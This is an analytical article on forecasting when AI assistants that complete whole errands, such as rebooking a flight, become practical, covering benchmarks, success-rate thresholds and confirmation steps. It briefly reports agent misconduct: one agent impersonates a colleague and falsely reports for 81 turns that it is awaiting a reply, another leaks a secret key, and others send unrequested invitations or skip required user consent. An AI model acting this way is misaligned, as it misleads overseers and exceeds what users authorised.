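# Forecasting when integrated AI assistants become practical from the state of their components

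## What an integrated assistant has to do

An integrated assistant is software that takes a request in ordinary language, finds the information it needs and completes the whole errand, including payment, across every service involved. Someone whose travel plans change would tell the assistant once instead of visiting the websites of the airline, the hotel and the bank. The assistant needs several abilities, or components, such as understanding a request, looking up facts and completing a purchase. Engineers develop and test these components separately, and some mature faster than others. Forecasters have often looked at the components that already worked and concluded that the whole assistant was near.

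That habit raises the questions of how a forecaster can use the state of the components to estimate when an integrated assistant will become practical, and how accurate such forecasts have been.

Chatbots and voice assistants with fixed commands are more familiar kinds of software that each do part of the job. A chatbot can explain how airlines handle changes or draft the email to the hotel, but the user still has to carry out the task. A voice assistant with fixed commands can act, but only in ways it was programmed to. It can set a timer because a programmer wrote that function and tied it to certain phrases, but it can't combine functions in an order that nobody planned.

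*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Keeling, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent that users address in natural language and whose function is to plan and execute sequences of actions on their behalf, in one or more domains, in line with their expectations. In one example, a user wants a restaurant table for the evening. The assistant asks about cuisine, place and time, checks the user's calendar, searches the web, offers some options, and then fills in and submits the restaurant's booking form. The definition is deliberately based on function, so a system that sends the wrong email is still an assistant, though a malfunctioning one. That is sensible for ethics, but a forecaster also needs a standard of reliability. Otherwise, the assistant counts as having arrived when a company releases a product meant to do the job, however often it fails. The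 definition also includes assistants that aren't integrated, such as an airline's service bot that can't communicate with the user's hotel.

The word "agent" helps even less. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the term has no widely accepted definition and instead uses five traits, including autonomy and goal-directed behaviour, which a system can have to different degrees. Two people can therefore agree on a forecast about "agents" and later disagree about whether it came true, which is less likely if the forecast names a specific errand.

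### One errand in ten steps

Take the request "Move my Friday flight to Saturday, keep the extra cost under $200 and tell the hotel." Four components cover the work:

- Understanding is working out what the user wants and judging the options against it, which includes noticing when the request is unclear.
- Retrieval is finding facts in inboxes, accounts and web pages.
- Action is operating other people's software so that something changes, for instance by filling in a form or sending a message.
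- Transactions are the actions that commit the user's money.

| Step | What it takes in the example | Component |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interpret the request | Work out which flight and which Saturday, and what counts toward the $200 | Understanding |
| 2. Find the booking | Locate the reservation in the user's email or airline account | Retrieval |
| 3. Read the fare rules | Establish whether the ticket allows a change, and at what fee | Retrieval |
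| 4. Search | List the Saturday flights on the route that have free seats | Retrieval |
| 5. Compare | Add up fare difference and fees for each flight, drop those over the limit, rank the rest | Understanding |
| 6. Ask if unclear | Put to the user whatever the request leaves open | Understanding |
| 7. Change the booking | Select the new flight in the airline's system | Action |
| 8. Pay | Charge the difference to a card the user has approved | Transactions |
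| 9. Notify the hotel | Send the new dates and get an acknowledgement | Action |
| 10. Confirm | Read the airline's and the hotel's records again, then report the result and the cost | Retrieval |

The first step is harder than it looks because "tell the hotel" could mean two things. If the Friday flight is the outbound one, the hotel has to hold the room for a guest who arrives a day late. If it is the flight home, the traveller needs an extra night, and only the traveller can decide whether its price counts toward the $200.

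Reading the fare rules also takes some thought. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test of customer-service software, sets out the policy of a simulated airline. Basic economy flights cannot be changed. Other bookings can, so long as the origin, destination and trip type stay the same. But a basic economy passenger may pay to move to a higher cabin on the same flights. On a literal reading, the traveller could therefore upgrade first and then change the flight, with both charges counting toward the $200. An assistant that stopped at the first rule would wrongly report that the change was impossible. Before any change, the agent also has to list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer, who must pay with a single credit card or gift card already on their profile. The simulated airline's software does not enforce these rules, so an agent that skips step 3 can easily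 make the opposite mistake, making a forbidden change without seeing an error message.

### Models, scaffolds and success rates

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often created automatically by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. Most models behind today's assistants are large language models, which take in text and produce text. Such a model cannot open a booking by itself. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a guide for individual users of chatbots, distinguishes agentic systems from chatbots by what developers add to the language model, such as memory, search engines and other external tools.

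The software that supplies these additions is the scaffold, which some developers call a harness. The scaffold passes the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and its inputs, such as a reservation lookup with a customer number. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the model produces a final message. The model and scaffold together form the system, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that a different scaffold can change which tasks a model solves even when its overall score does not improve. A component is an ability and need not be a separate piece of software, so one language model may supply the understanding and also choose every action.

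A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The airline part of τ²-bench has 50 tasks, which use a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read the database and six that change it, and a second language model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes the scoring rule, which comes from an earlier benchmark, τ-bench. An attempt succeeds if the database ends in exactly the state that the correct actions would have produced and the agent's messages contain all the information the task required. A program checks the messages by searching for set strings. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

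*AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses these airline tasks and records whether the agent complied with the airline's policy, but gives compliance no weight in the score, much as the original does. An agent could therefore change a flight without waiting for the customer's "yes" and still pass if the database ended up correct, though most travellers would call that a failure. The simulated customer also affects the score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The average score moved by about 15 percentage points, and the gap between the best and worst results on the airline tasks reached 28 points. A success rate therefore describes a model, a scaffold, a simulated customer and a scoring rule together, and a forecaster who quotes it for the model alone omits the other three.

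### Why good parts need not make a good whole

The flight errand can fail even if each component does well on its own test, most obviously because a mistake in one step affects later ones. If step 2 finds the wrong Friday booking, the assistant may then read that ticket's rules correctly, find the best price for a flight the user never meant to change, and send the hotel the wrong date. Even small chances of error at each step also add up over ten steps.

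*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents share a task. In the median run, the first fault appeared 18% of the way through, or around the second step of a ten-step errand. The median gap between the first fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the study covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often such systems fail. It does suggest that a check at the end of an errand would come long after the first error.

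Wang and colleagues retell a case in which an agent failed with no obvious lack of skill with software. The agent, working in a simulated company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. It renamed the chat account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A test of the action component would count both renaming the account and sending the message as successes. The scaffold cannot always fix an error by returning the agent to an earlier state, because this does not undo the agent's actions in the outside world. Wang and colleagues point out that a restored agent can repeat those actions, including payments. If the connection dropped between steps 8 and 9, a restarted assistant might pay for the Saturday flight twice.

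An agent can fail at a long job because it inherits mistakes from earlier steps, but also because it does some steps less well than it would on their own. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on a seven-stage analysis that starts from video of fruit flies and ends in statistical tests. The agents did several stages reliably when given one at a time. When given the whole job at once, they passed less often on some of those same stages, including ones scored independently of anything earlier in the pipeline. Nearly half of the files submitted for two of the stages did not follow the required interface, although the instructions contained the same information as before. When the researchers replaced the output of every earlier stage with correct data and scored only the last stage, results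 improved a good deal, but one of the two agents still did worse than it had on that stage alone. Inherited mistakes therefore explained only part of the loss. The study covers one scientific pipeline, with three trials per setting and models from early 2026, and its task is very different from booking travel. Still, few studies separate the two causes, and a forecaster who only multiplies the success rates of separate steps will miss the loss that comes from doing those steps inside a larger job.

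An integrated assistant also has to pass information correctly between its components. Suppose the best Saturday flight leaves late in the evening and lands after midnight. Retrieval correctly returns "Saturday", but the hotel's form requires the date of arrival, and the assistant enters Saturday when the guest will arrive on Sunday. Neither component has broken its own rules. In conventional software, programmers guard against this by specifying exactly what each module takes in and returns, so improving a module improves the system. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) argues that machine-learned models rarely behave like such modules, because nobody has an explicit specification of what they do.

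Improving one component can make the whole system worse. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes this in a photo-captioning system, and *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) reproduces an example. The system was given a faulty list of detected objects and wrote a decent caption about a teddy bear on top of a computer. When researchers corrected the list, the system wrote a worse caption, about a person in glasses holding the bear on top of a keyboard. This can happen when a later component has adapted to the usual mistakes of an earlier one.

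Gains do not simply add up either. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of scaffolds for coding agents, three improvements tested one at a time raised a benchmark score by 11.1 percentage points in total, but the full scaffold that included all three gained only 7.3. The study attributes this partly to several parts prompting the same re-checking, so that the agent used its turns repeating it. A gain can also depend on another component. *CAFE* (2026) observes that a stronger model may help only when retrieval is good. In the flight example, a model that compares fares well still cannot choose a cheap Saturday seat that the search missed. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem with response times, where a model can keep within its own limit while the agent that depends on it exceeds the limit for the whole task.

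Finally, the errand depends partly on decisions by other companies. The airline decides whether its website admits software acting for a customer, and the bank decides whether to accept a payment that the cardholders did not make themselves. Neither question arises in the simulated airline of Barres and colleagues, because the agent works for the airline, uses its tools and charges a payment method already on file. A traveller's assistant works for the customer, so it could complete all 50 simulated tasks and still be unable to log in to a real airline's website.

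### What a probabilistic forecast is

A probabilistic forecast states how likely an event is, not just that it will happen. For a technology, it usually gives either a probability by a date, such as "60% that an assistant can do this errand by the end of 2028," or a median with a range, such as "median mid-2028, with an 80% range from early 2027 to 2036." (The numbers are invented.) Both describe the same curve. If T is the date on which the event happens, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the forecaster's probability that it has happened by time t. A probability by a date is one point on that curve. The median is the date when F reaches 0.5, and the 80% range usually runs from the date when F reaches 0.1 to the date when it reaches 0.9. If a forecaster gives a 15% chance that the event never happens, that range has no upper end, because F never reaches 0.9.

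The forecaster's probability and a success rate are both percentages, but a success rate is the measured share of attempts that succeed, while the probability is a degree of belief about an event that will either happen or not. One sentence can contain both, as in "a 30% chance that by the end of 2027 some assistant completes 95% of errands like this one." A single outcome cannot show that the 30% was wrong, but over many forecasts, events that a good forecaster puts at 30% should happen about three times in ten.

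Forecasters need to define the event before they can predict its date. An assistant could rebook a flight in a public demonstration years before ordinary travellers let it do so unsupervised, so the two events need separate dates.

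## Deciding what counts as practical

A forecast that assistants will be "practical by 2028" cannot be judged right or wrong until someone specifies what has to happen by then. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide to forecasting questions from the company FutureSearch, gives the simpler example "Will Waymo expand to London?" For Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, expanding could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart.

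Even ordinary words can cause disputes when they are left undefined. The research organisation Rethink Priorities describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured-meat item for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won because the terms did not define "regularly sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to settle it.

The forecasting website Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, recommends a check devised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question is too vague if even a clairvoyant couldn't give it a definite answer. "Will assistants be practical by 2028?" fails because someone who had watched every flight change that assistants attempted that year would still have to decide how many failures are too many. Metaculus suggests replacing a vague question like this with several specific ones that together cover it.

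### Four milestones

Four events cover most of what people mean when they say that an assistant has arrived.

| Milestone | Test for the flight errand |
|---|---|
| Shown | An unedited recording or an independent witness confirms that a system completed all ten steps once, with a real airline and a real hotel |
| Released | Any adult in a named country can sign up without an invitation, and the product is allowed to change and pay for flights |
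| Dependable | In an independent test on real bookings, the success rate is above the level at which using the assistant pays |
| Widely used | One of the world's ten largest airlines reports that customers' own assistants made over 5% of its online booking changes in a quarter |

Microsoft describes a 1998 national television commercial in which the researcher Eric Horvitz demonstrated LookOut, a program that scheduled meetings from the text of emails. An advertiser can choose the best take, so the test for "shown" requires an unedited recording.

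"Released" needs a careful definition because companies often launch products in stages. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company first offered Operator, a web-browsing agent, to a limited group as a research preview, and trained it to refuse some tasks, including banking transactions. An assistant that is on sale but refuses to pay for flights does not count as released for this errand.

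The 5% in the last row comes from State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?*, which predicts that a major retailer will report more than 5% of online sales from purchases that an agent completed. It distinguishes these from purchases that AI only influenced. The software company Salesforce estimated that AI influenced about 20% of global online holiday sales in 2025, or $262 billion, but no major retailer had published a figure for completed purchases when the page appeared. The prediction also requires spending on advertising to AI agents to reach $5 billion, which is harder to judge because nobody publishes a running total. The airline version has a weakness too, since an airline may be unable to tell whether a customer or the customer's software filled in a form.

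### The success rate a user needs

"Dependable" needs a number, and the number depends on what success and failure are worth to the user. Let p be the probability that the assistant completes the errand correctly, B the value of success, L the loss from failure and c the cost of checking. If doing the errand by hand counts as zero, the expected gain from using the assistant is

pB − (1 − p)L − c,

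which is positive when

p > (L + c) / (B + L).

Suppose a correct booking saves the traveller $10 worth of time and a wrong one costs $200. One failure then cancels the gains from 20 successes, so with no check, the assistant must succeed 95.2% of the time (200/210) to break even.

Now suppose the assistant shows the traveller the new flight and its price before paying. Reading the details takes $2 worth of attention and catches nine errors in ten, which the traveller then handles by hand. The expected loss from a failure drops from $200 to $20, and the required success rate becomes (20 + 2)/(10 + 20), or 73.3%. The same assistant could therefore be worth using only with a confirmation step.

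All these amounts are illustrative, though the nine errors in ten is similar to a figure OpenAI reported for its Operator product. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight could be reversed easily within a few minutes. The other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI says that confirmations cut the risk by about 90%, but does not explain how it measured this. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. If it asked as often before its mistakes, users would have had to spot about 98% of the errors they were shown to reach a 90% reduction, which is a lot to expect of people approving routine purchases.

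The required success rate is very sensitive to that assumption, rising from 73.3% to 92.7% if the traveller catches only half the errors. Repeated checks are irritating and also raise the required rate. The newsletter thezvi noted that Operator often asked for verification several times, so the user saved less time. If the traveller had to confirm three times at $2 each, and caught no more errors than with one confirmation, the required rate would be 86.7%. If checking costs $10, as much as the errand is worth, no success rate is high enough.

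Rare, very large losses are harder to include. If one failure in a hundred cost $20,000 and the rest cost $200 each, the average loss would be $398 and the required rate without a check would be 97.5%. But a short test would probably miss the $20,000 failure, and a user who could not afford that loss should not rely on an average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety violations out of its overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an average can hide a 1% chance of catastrophe.

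### When software should act, ask or do nothing

This way of reasoning about assistants goes back to 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, explained how LookOut decided whether to step in. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz then gave each of four outcomes a utility, a number for how good it is for the user:

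| | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts | u(A,G) | u(A,¬G) |
| Software does not act | u(¬A,G) | u(¬A,¬G) |

The expected utility of acting is p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G), and that of not acting is p·u(¬A,G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A,¬G). The software should choose whichever is higher. Setting the two equal gives the threshold p*, above which it should act:

p* = H / (H + G), where H = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) and G = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G).

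In this last formula, H is the harm from an unwanted action and G is the gain from a wanted one. Setting H = L and G = B gives a threshold of L/(B + L), which is the flight formula without a check. But p has a different meaning in each case. Horvitz's p is the chance that the user wants the action, while the p in the flight example is the chance that the assistant carries it out correctly. A traveller who has asked for a new flight clearly wants one, so most of the doubt is about whether the assistant will book it correctly.

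Horvitz also considered having the assistant ask the user. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but less useful than doing what the user wants. There are therefore two thresholds, one for asking rather than doing nothing and a higher one for acting rather than asking. In the flight example, using the assistant is worth 30p − 22 dollars with a confirmation and 210p − 200 dollars without one. Asking is better than doing the errand by hand when p is above 73.3%, but acting without asking is better than asking only when p is above 98.9%. At 95.2%, where unattended use breaks even with doing the errand by hand, using the assistant with a confirmation is still worth about $6.57. The 95.2% threshold therefore applies only to travellers who cannot be reached, and those who can answer a message should keep confirming until p reaches 98.9%.

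The thresholds also change with the situation. Horvitz points out that the threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an interruption does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because inaction does more harm. If a traveller has a refundable ticket, a wrong booking might cost only $20, and the required rate without a check would fall to 66.7%.

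An assistant can also reduce the harm from its mistakes by attempting less. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user continue. Similarly, an unsure flight assistant could list three Saturday flights and leave the purchase to the traveller.

### Why supervised use comes first

In supervised use, the user checks or confirms an action before it takes effect, while in unattended use it takes effect without a check. The two uses require different success rates, so they become practical at different dates. If the failure rate halved every year, an assistant would need about two and a half years to get from a 73.3% success rate to 95.2%, and about another two to reach 98.9%. The halving is only an assumption, but a forecast that gives one date for both uses could be wrong by years for one of them.

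OpenAI designed its next agent for supervised use as well. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent prompts the user for confirmation before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In the company's own tests, it did so in 91% of the cases that called for it, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in 100% of financial transactions. These figures don't measure how often users noticed a mistake.

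Supervision also helps to explain why coding assistants spread before assistants that run errands. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. They add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful under review yet unacceptable on its own. A programmer can run tests on the code and discard it if they fail. Suppose a working change is worth $50, a discarded one wastes $10 and testing costs $5. The required success rate is then only 25%. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

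Usage data fit this explanation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls (single actions that agents take through software) from the company's business customers. Software engineering made up nearly 50% of the calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The sample covers one company's customers, that company's own model classified the calls, and counting single actions gives extra weight to long coding jobs. Programmers were also the first to build such tools, so ease of checking is probably only part of the reason software engineering leads.

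The same study shows people moving gradually away from approving every step. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users, which suggests that many were still watching. Watching and interrupting works well for code, which programmers can correct before release, but less well for a non-refundable ticket, because interrupting after the payment is too late.

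### Cost and delay

A success rate does not measure what the user pays for each success. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 80% of the time, the average cost per success is $1.25, provided that failures are harmless, the user notices them and each retry has the same chance of success. Likewise, if each attempt takes 12 minutes, the average time per success is 15 minutes. When failures do harm, the formula should include the price of an attempt as well as the cost of checking. A $1 charge per attempt raises the required success rate for the flight errand from 73.3% to 76.7% with a confirmation, and from 95.2% to 95.7% without one.

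Averages can also hide large differences between attempts. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents five times on each task and found that computing use varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. A user paying a fixed subscription might not care about this variation, but the company providing the subscription would. Delay matters most when it takes up the traveller's attention or when the cheap seats sell out while the assistant works.

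### A bad question and a better one

"Will AI assistants be able to handle flight changes by 2028?" is a bad forecasting question. A single demonstration might satisfy "able", an airline's own chatbot might count as an assistant, and "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of the year. A better question about unattended dependability would be:

> Before January 1, 2029 (UTC), will an assistant on general sale in the United States complete at least 192 of 200 flight errands, without any confirmation from the user, in a test published by an organisation independent of its developer? Each errand is to move a real booking by one day within a stated cost limit and tell a real hotel about the change. An errand counts as complete if the airline's and hotel's records match the request, the change stays within the limit, the assistant takes at most 30 minutes and the user pays at most $1 for its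 work. Errands where no permitted change fits the limit do not count toward the 200. If nobody publishes such a test in time, the answer is No.

The pass mark is the lowest whole number above 95.7% of 200. An assistant whose true success rate was exactly 95.7% would pass about half the time by chance. The question relies on a published test because Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and making 200 bookings would take far longer.

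If a forecasting question is settled by a published test, the forecast must include the chance that someone runs the test and publishes the result in time. Someone who gives a 60% chance that a good enough assistant will exist, and a 50% chance that it would then be tested and the result published in time, should answer 30%. Forecasters should also record the 60% separately, or readers may take the lower number as doubt about the technology. A question about scoring 95% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench would be much easier to settle, but those tasks do not test a traveller's own assistant.

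## Measuring each component: understanding, retrieval, action and transactions

Most published evidence about assistants comes from tests that cover only part of an assistant's job. To use a score from one of these tests, a forecaster needs to know what the system was given, what counted as success and which difficulties the test left out.

The tests do not separate the components cleanly. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) lists the abilities that 19 language-model benchmarks require. Each benchmark requires the model to follow instructions and to use at least one other ability, such as reasoning or calling tools. A model may therefore score low on a search test because it misread the question. These benchmarks are attractive because they are cheap to run. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, one item of an instruction-following test costs about $0.006, while one task of the assistant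 benchmark GAIA costs about $0.38.

### Understanding

The understanding component takes a spoken or typed request and returns either a goal with its limits (for example, Saturday instead of Friday, at most $200 extra) or a question for the user.

If the request is spoken, the software first has to turn sound into words. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. This rate counts every error equally, even though some matter much more than others. If the software mishears one letter of a booking code in a 200-word call, the word error rate is only 0.5%, but the assistant can't find the booking.

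*τ-Voice* measures the consequences of such mistakes. It has 278 customer-service tasks for retail, airline and telecom companies, with a simulated customer who has an accent, speaks over background noise and sometimes interrupts. It is scored the same way as the text version. According to Barres and colleagues, the main bottleneck is verifying the customer's identity, because an agent that mishears a name or an email address cannot do the rest of the task. In their first results, voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and 26–38% with realistic audio. The best text agents completed about 85%.

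Voice scores have risen quickly since then. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a page from the customer-service software company behind these tests, puts the best score at 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026. The latest increase alone was 29 percentage points, so an April score may be well below what voice agents could do by October. The 85% for text is the closest thing to a ceiling. Comparing voice scores with it shows how much agents lose by having to listen, but not how well a human clerk would do.

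Once the assistant has the right words, it has to follow them. IFEval, one of the cheap tests that Song and colleagues list, has 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, gives no IFEval score. In any case, rules are much easier to follow in a short prompt, where they are all in view, than during a long errand. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of operating a desktop computer, agents handled individual clicks and commands well but lost track of limits the user had set. A flight assistant with the same weakness could note the $200 limit in step 1 and ignore it when paying in step 8.

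Understanding also includes noticing that a request is unclear. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this with 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, of which 45 are ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the Q3 plan, but the thread contains two messages from Alice with the same subject. Forwarding either without asking counts as an unauthorized action. Such a test also needs many clear requests, because an agent could catch every ambiguity by asking about everything, which would make it tiresome to use.

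*OSWorld 2.0* includes a simulated user who can answer questions from a limited set of facts, and six of its 108 tasks test whether the agent asks questions at the right times. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% of the available credit on those six tasks, and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models judge when to ask, because there are only six tasks and the credit also covers everything else in them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, but it gives examples rather than a score.

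### Retrieval

Retrieval takes a question and a source to search, and returns the facts the assistant needs. The public web and the user's own records pose different problems, so good results on one are weak evidence of good results on the other.

BrowseComp is a widely used test of web search. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. OpenAI reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.4% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. When OpenAI built the test in 2025, people with about two hours per question solved about 29% of them. Search agents now do far better than people on these questions, probably in part because they can keep reading web pages long after a person would give up.

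The flight errand needs a different kind of search from BrowseComp, where the answers stay the same. The number of free seats on Saturday can change from minute to minute. The assistant also needs every relevant fact, not just one, because a single missed fee could push the cost above $200.

Reading fare rules is more like the banking test in τ³-bench, which Barres and colleagues released in March 2026. The agent has access to 698 internal documents, about 195,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and must find the right policy before it acts. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. When the researchers supplied exactly the documents each task needed, the success rate rose to only about 40%. Imperfect retrieval accounted for about 15 points of the shortfall, and the other 60 remained even with the right documents. Replacing one component's output with correct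 data is especially useful to a forecaster because it shows the most that the whole system could gain from improving that component alone.

Retrieval from private records is harder to test because people rarely publish their inboxes and bank statements. *OSWorld 2.0* instead gives each task an invented user whose emails, accounts and files agree with one another. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by matching e-tickets and receipts in the user's email with bank charges and looking up the employee's details in an earlier claim. A new email can change the task while the agent works. Agents did worst on tasks where they had to recover facts missing from the request, track many items or reconcile conflicting records.

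A traveller's inbox can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If the airline has already moved the Friday flight once, the inbox contains two confirmations, and the older one gives the wrong departure time. *Task Success Is Not Enough* includes a similar test, in which the user asks for a reply to the latest request for a packet, but the inbox also contains an older request and a newer look-alike from a different sender.

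Memory over months is harder still. Suppose the traveller said in March that she never flies before eight, and in July that early flights are now fine. The assistant has to find both remarks and apply the later one. Developers often publish a simpler test, in which the model searches one very long text. In OpenAI's version, MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 73.8% when the conversation contains eight such requests and runs to roughly 500,000 to a million tokens.

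In MRCR, the model receives the whole text at once. An assistant used for months would also have to choose what to store and notice when a stored fact goes out of date. OpenAI describes an experimental feature in Codex, its coding agent, that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job. That should help with a large programming project, but the launch results include no test of remembering a user's preferences over months, which the 96.3% score doesn't measure.

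### Action

Once the assistant has made a decision, such as to take the 10:15 flight on Saturday, the action component carries it out in someone else's software. It can call a tool that the software provides, or click and type on the screen as a person would.

Tests of tool calling check whether the agent picks the right function and gives it the right inputs. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, the simulated customer also has tools, so the agent sometimes has to guide the customer through a step. The top telecom score in LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, a list of published results, is 95.3%, recorded in June 2026. With scores this high, the test can barely distinguish good systems from better ones. The company also supplies the tools, as in the simulated airline, whereas a traveller's assistant may have to use a hotel's website because the hotel offers no tools.

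Some screen tests measure only whether a model can find a control. In ScreenSpot-Pro, the model receives a screenshot of professional software and must locate one button or menu. OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The instruction specifies the target and the task ends after one click, so the test does not measure whether the model can choose what to click or what to do next.

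OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on computer tasks that may involve email, banking sites, office software and files. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. When the agent finishes, the grader checks the state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, the binary score is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints that pass. In *OSWorld 2.0*, published in June 2026, the best system was Claude Opus 4.8, which completed 20.6% of tasks in full, had a partial score of 54.8% and cost about $72 per task.

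Three months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This isn't directly comparable with the 20.6%, which is the share of tasks completed, because the 72.6% includes credit for partly completed tasks. It also comes from a subset of tasks that work without an internet connection, and from an August release of the benchmark that changed some tasks and their grading.

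The choice of score makes the biggest difference. If all ten steps in the flight errand counted equally, an assistant that did everything except tell the hotel would have a partial score of 90% and a binary score of zero. The June score to compare with Astra's 72.6% is therefore Opus 4.8's 54.8%, though the two figures cover different tasks. Leaving out the online tasks may matter less. Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 70.2% on the offline subset in OpenAI's table and 70.6% in Anthropic's own run, though the two runs may also have differed in other ways.

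Binary scores have improved since June, but much less than 72.6% suggests. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, which collects results from many developers, shows how the two scores compare:

| System | Partial score | Full completion | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, its developer |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark |
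| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, its developer, which also helped create the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, its developer, with modified tasks and grading |

Astra's partial score falls within the range of the last four systems, so it probably fully completes between a quarter and two fifths of the tasks. The best result without Anthropic's modifications is 32.0%. The system with that score has a lead over Claude Opus 5 that is too small to show that it is better, because with 108 tasks the standard error of a score near 32% is about 4.5 percentage points.

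The flight errand is much shorter than most of these tasks, but that may help less than one would expect. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20–24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed any of the tasks that take a person over 163 minutes.

Two people independently completed each task while the researchers were checking the benchmark, which shows that the tasks are possible but doesn't measure how often people succeed at a task they haven't seen before. On the original OSWorld, people completed about 72% of tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed an agent at 90.2% on the repaired version in August 2026. A forecaster who relied on that older test would have concluded that agents were already better than people at using computers.

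OSWorld 2.0 is still easier than real use in some ways. Its websites are copies run by the researchers, so agents don't face the changing layouts and bot blocking found on live sites. The main score also omits much of the damage an agent can do while completing a task. In one run, an agent successfully uploaded a project but published a secret access key with it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* includes a calendar task in which the user wants to move a review to 11am. The event includes people from outside the company, and an agent that sends them all new invitations has done something the user didn't ask for. Newer models may be more careful. OpenAI reports failure rates of 2.4% for Astra and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal set of computer tasks it chose to provoke misbehaviour.

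### Transactions

The transaction component takes an approved purchase and a payment method and must return a payment that matches the booking. Mistakes at this stage are unusually harmful. *SABER* (2025) compared actions that change the database with actions that only read it, using airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Changes made up about 14–18% of all steps. One wrong change cut the odds of success by 57–82%, while a comparable reading mistake cut them by 7–15%. If an agent would otherwise succeed 80% of the time, one wrong change lowers its success rate to 42–63%, while a reading mistake leaves it at 77% or more.

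The original τ-bench had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Like its successor, τ²-bench, it used a simulated customer, a written policy and a check of the final database. The agent also had to establish who the customer was.

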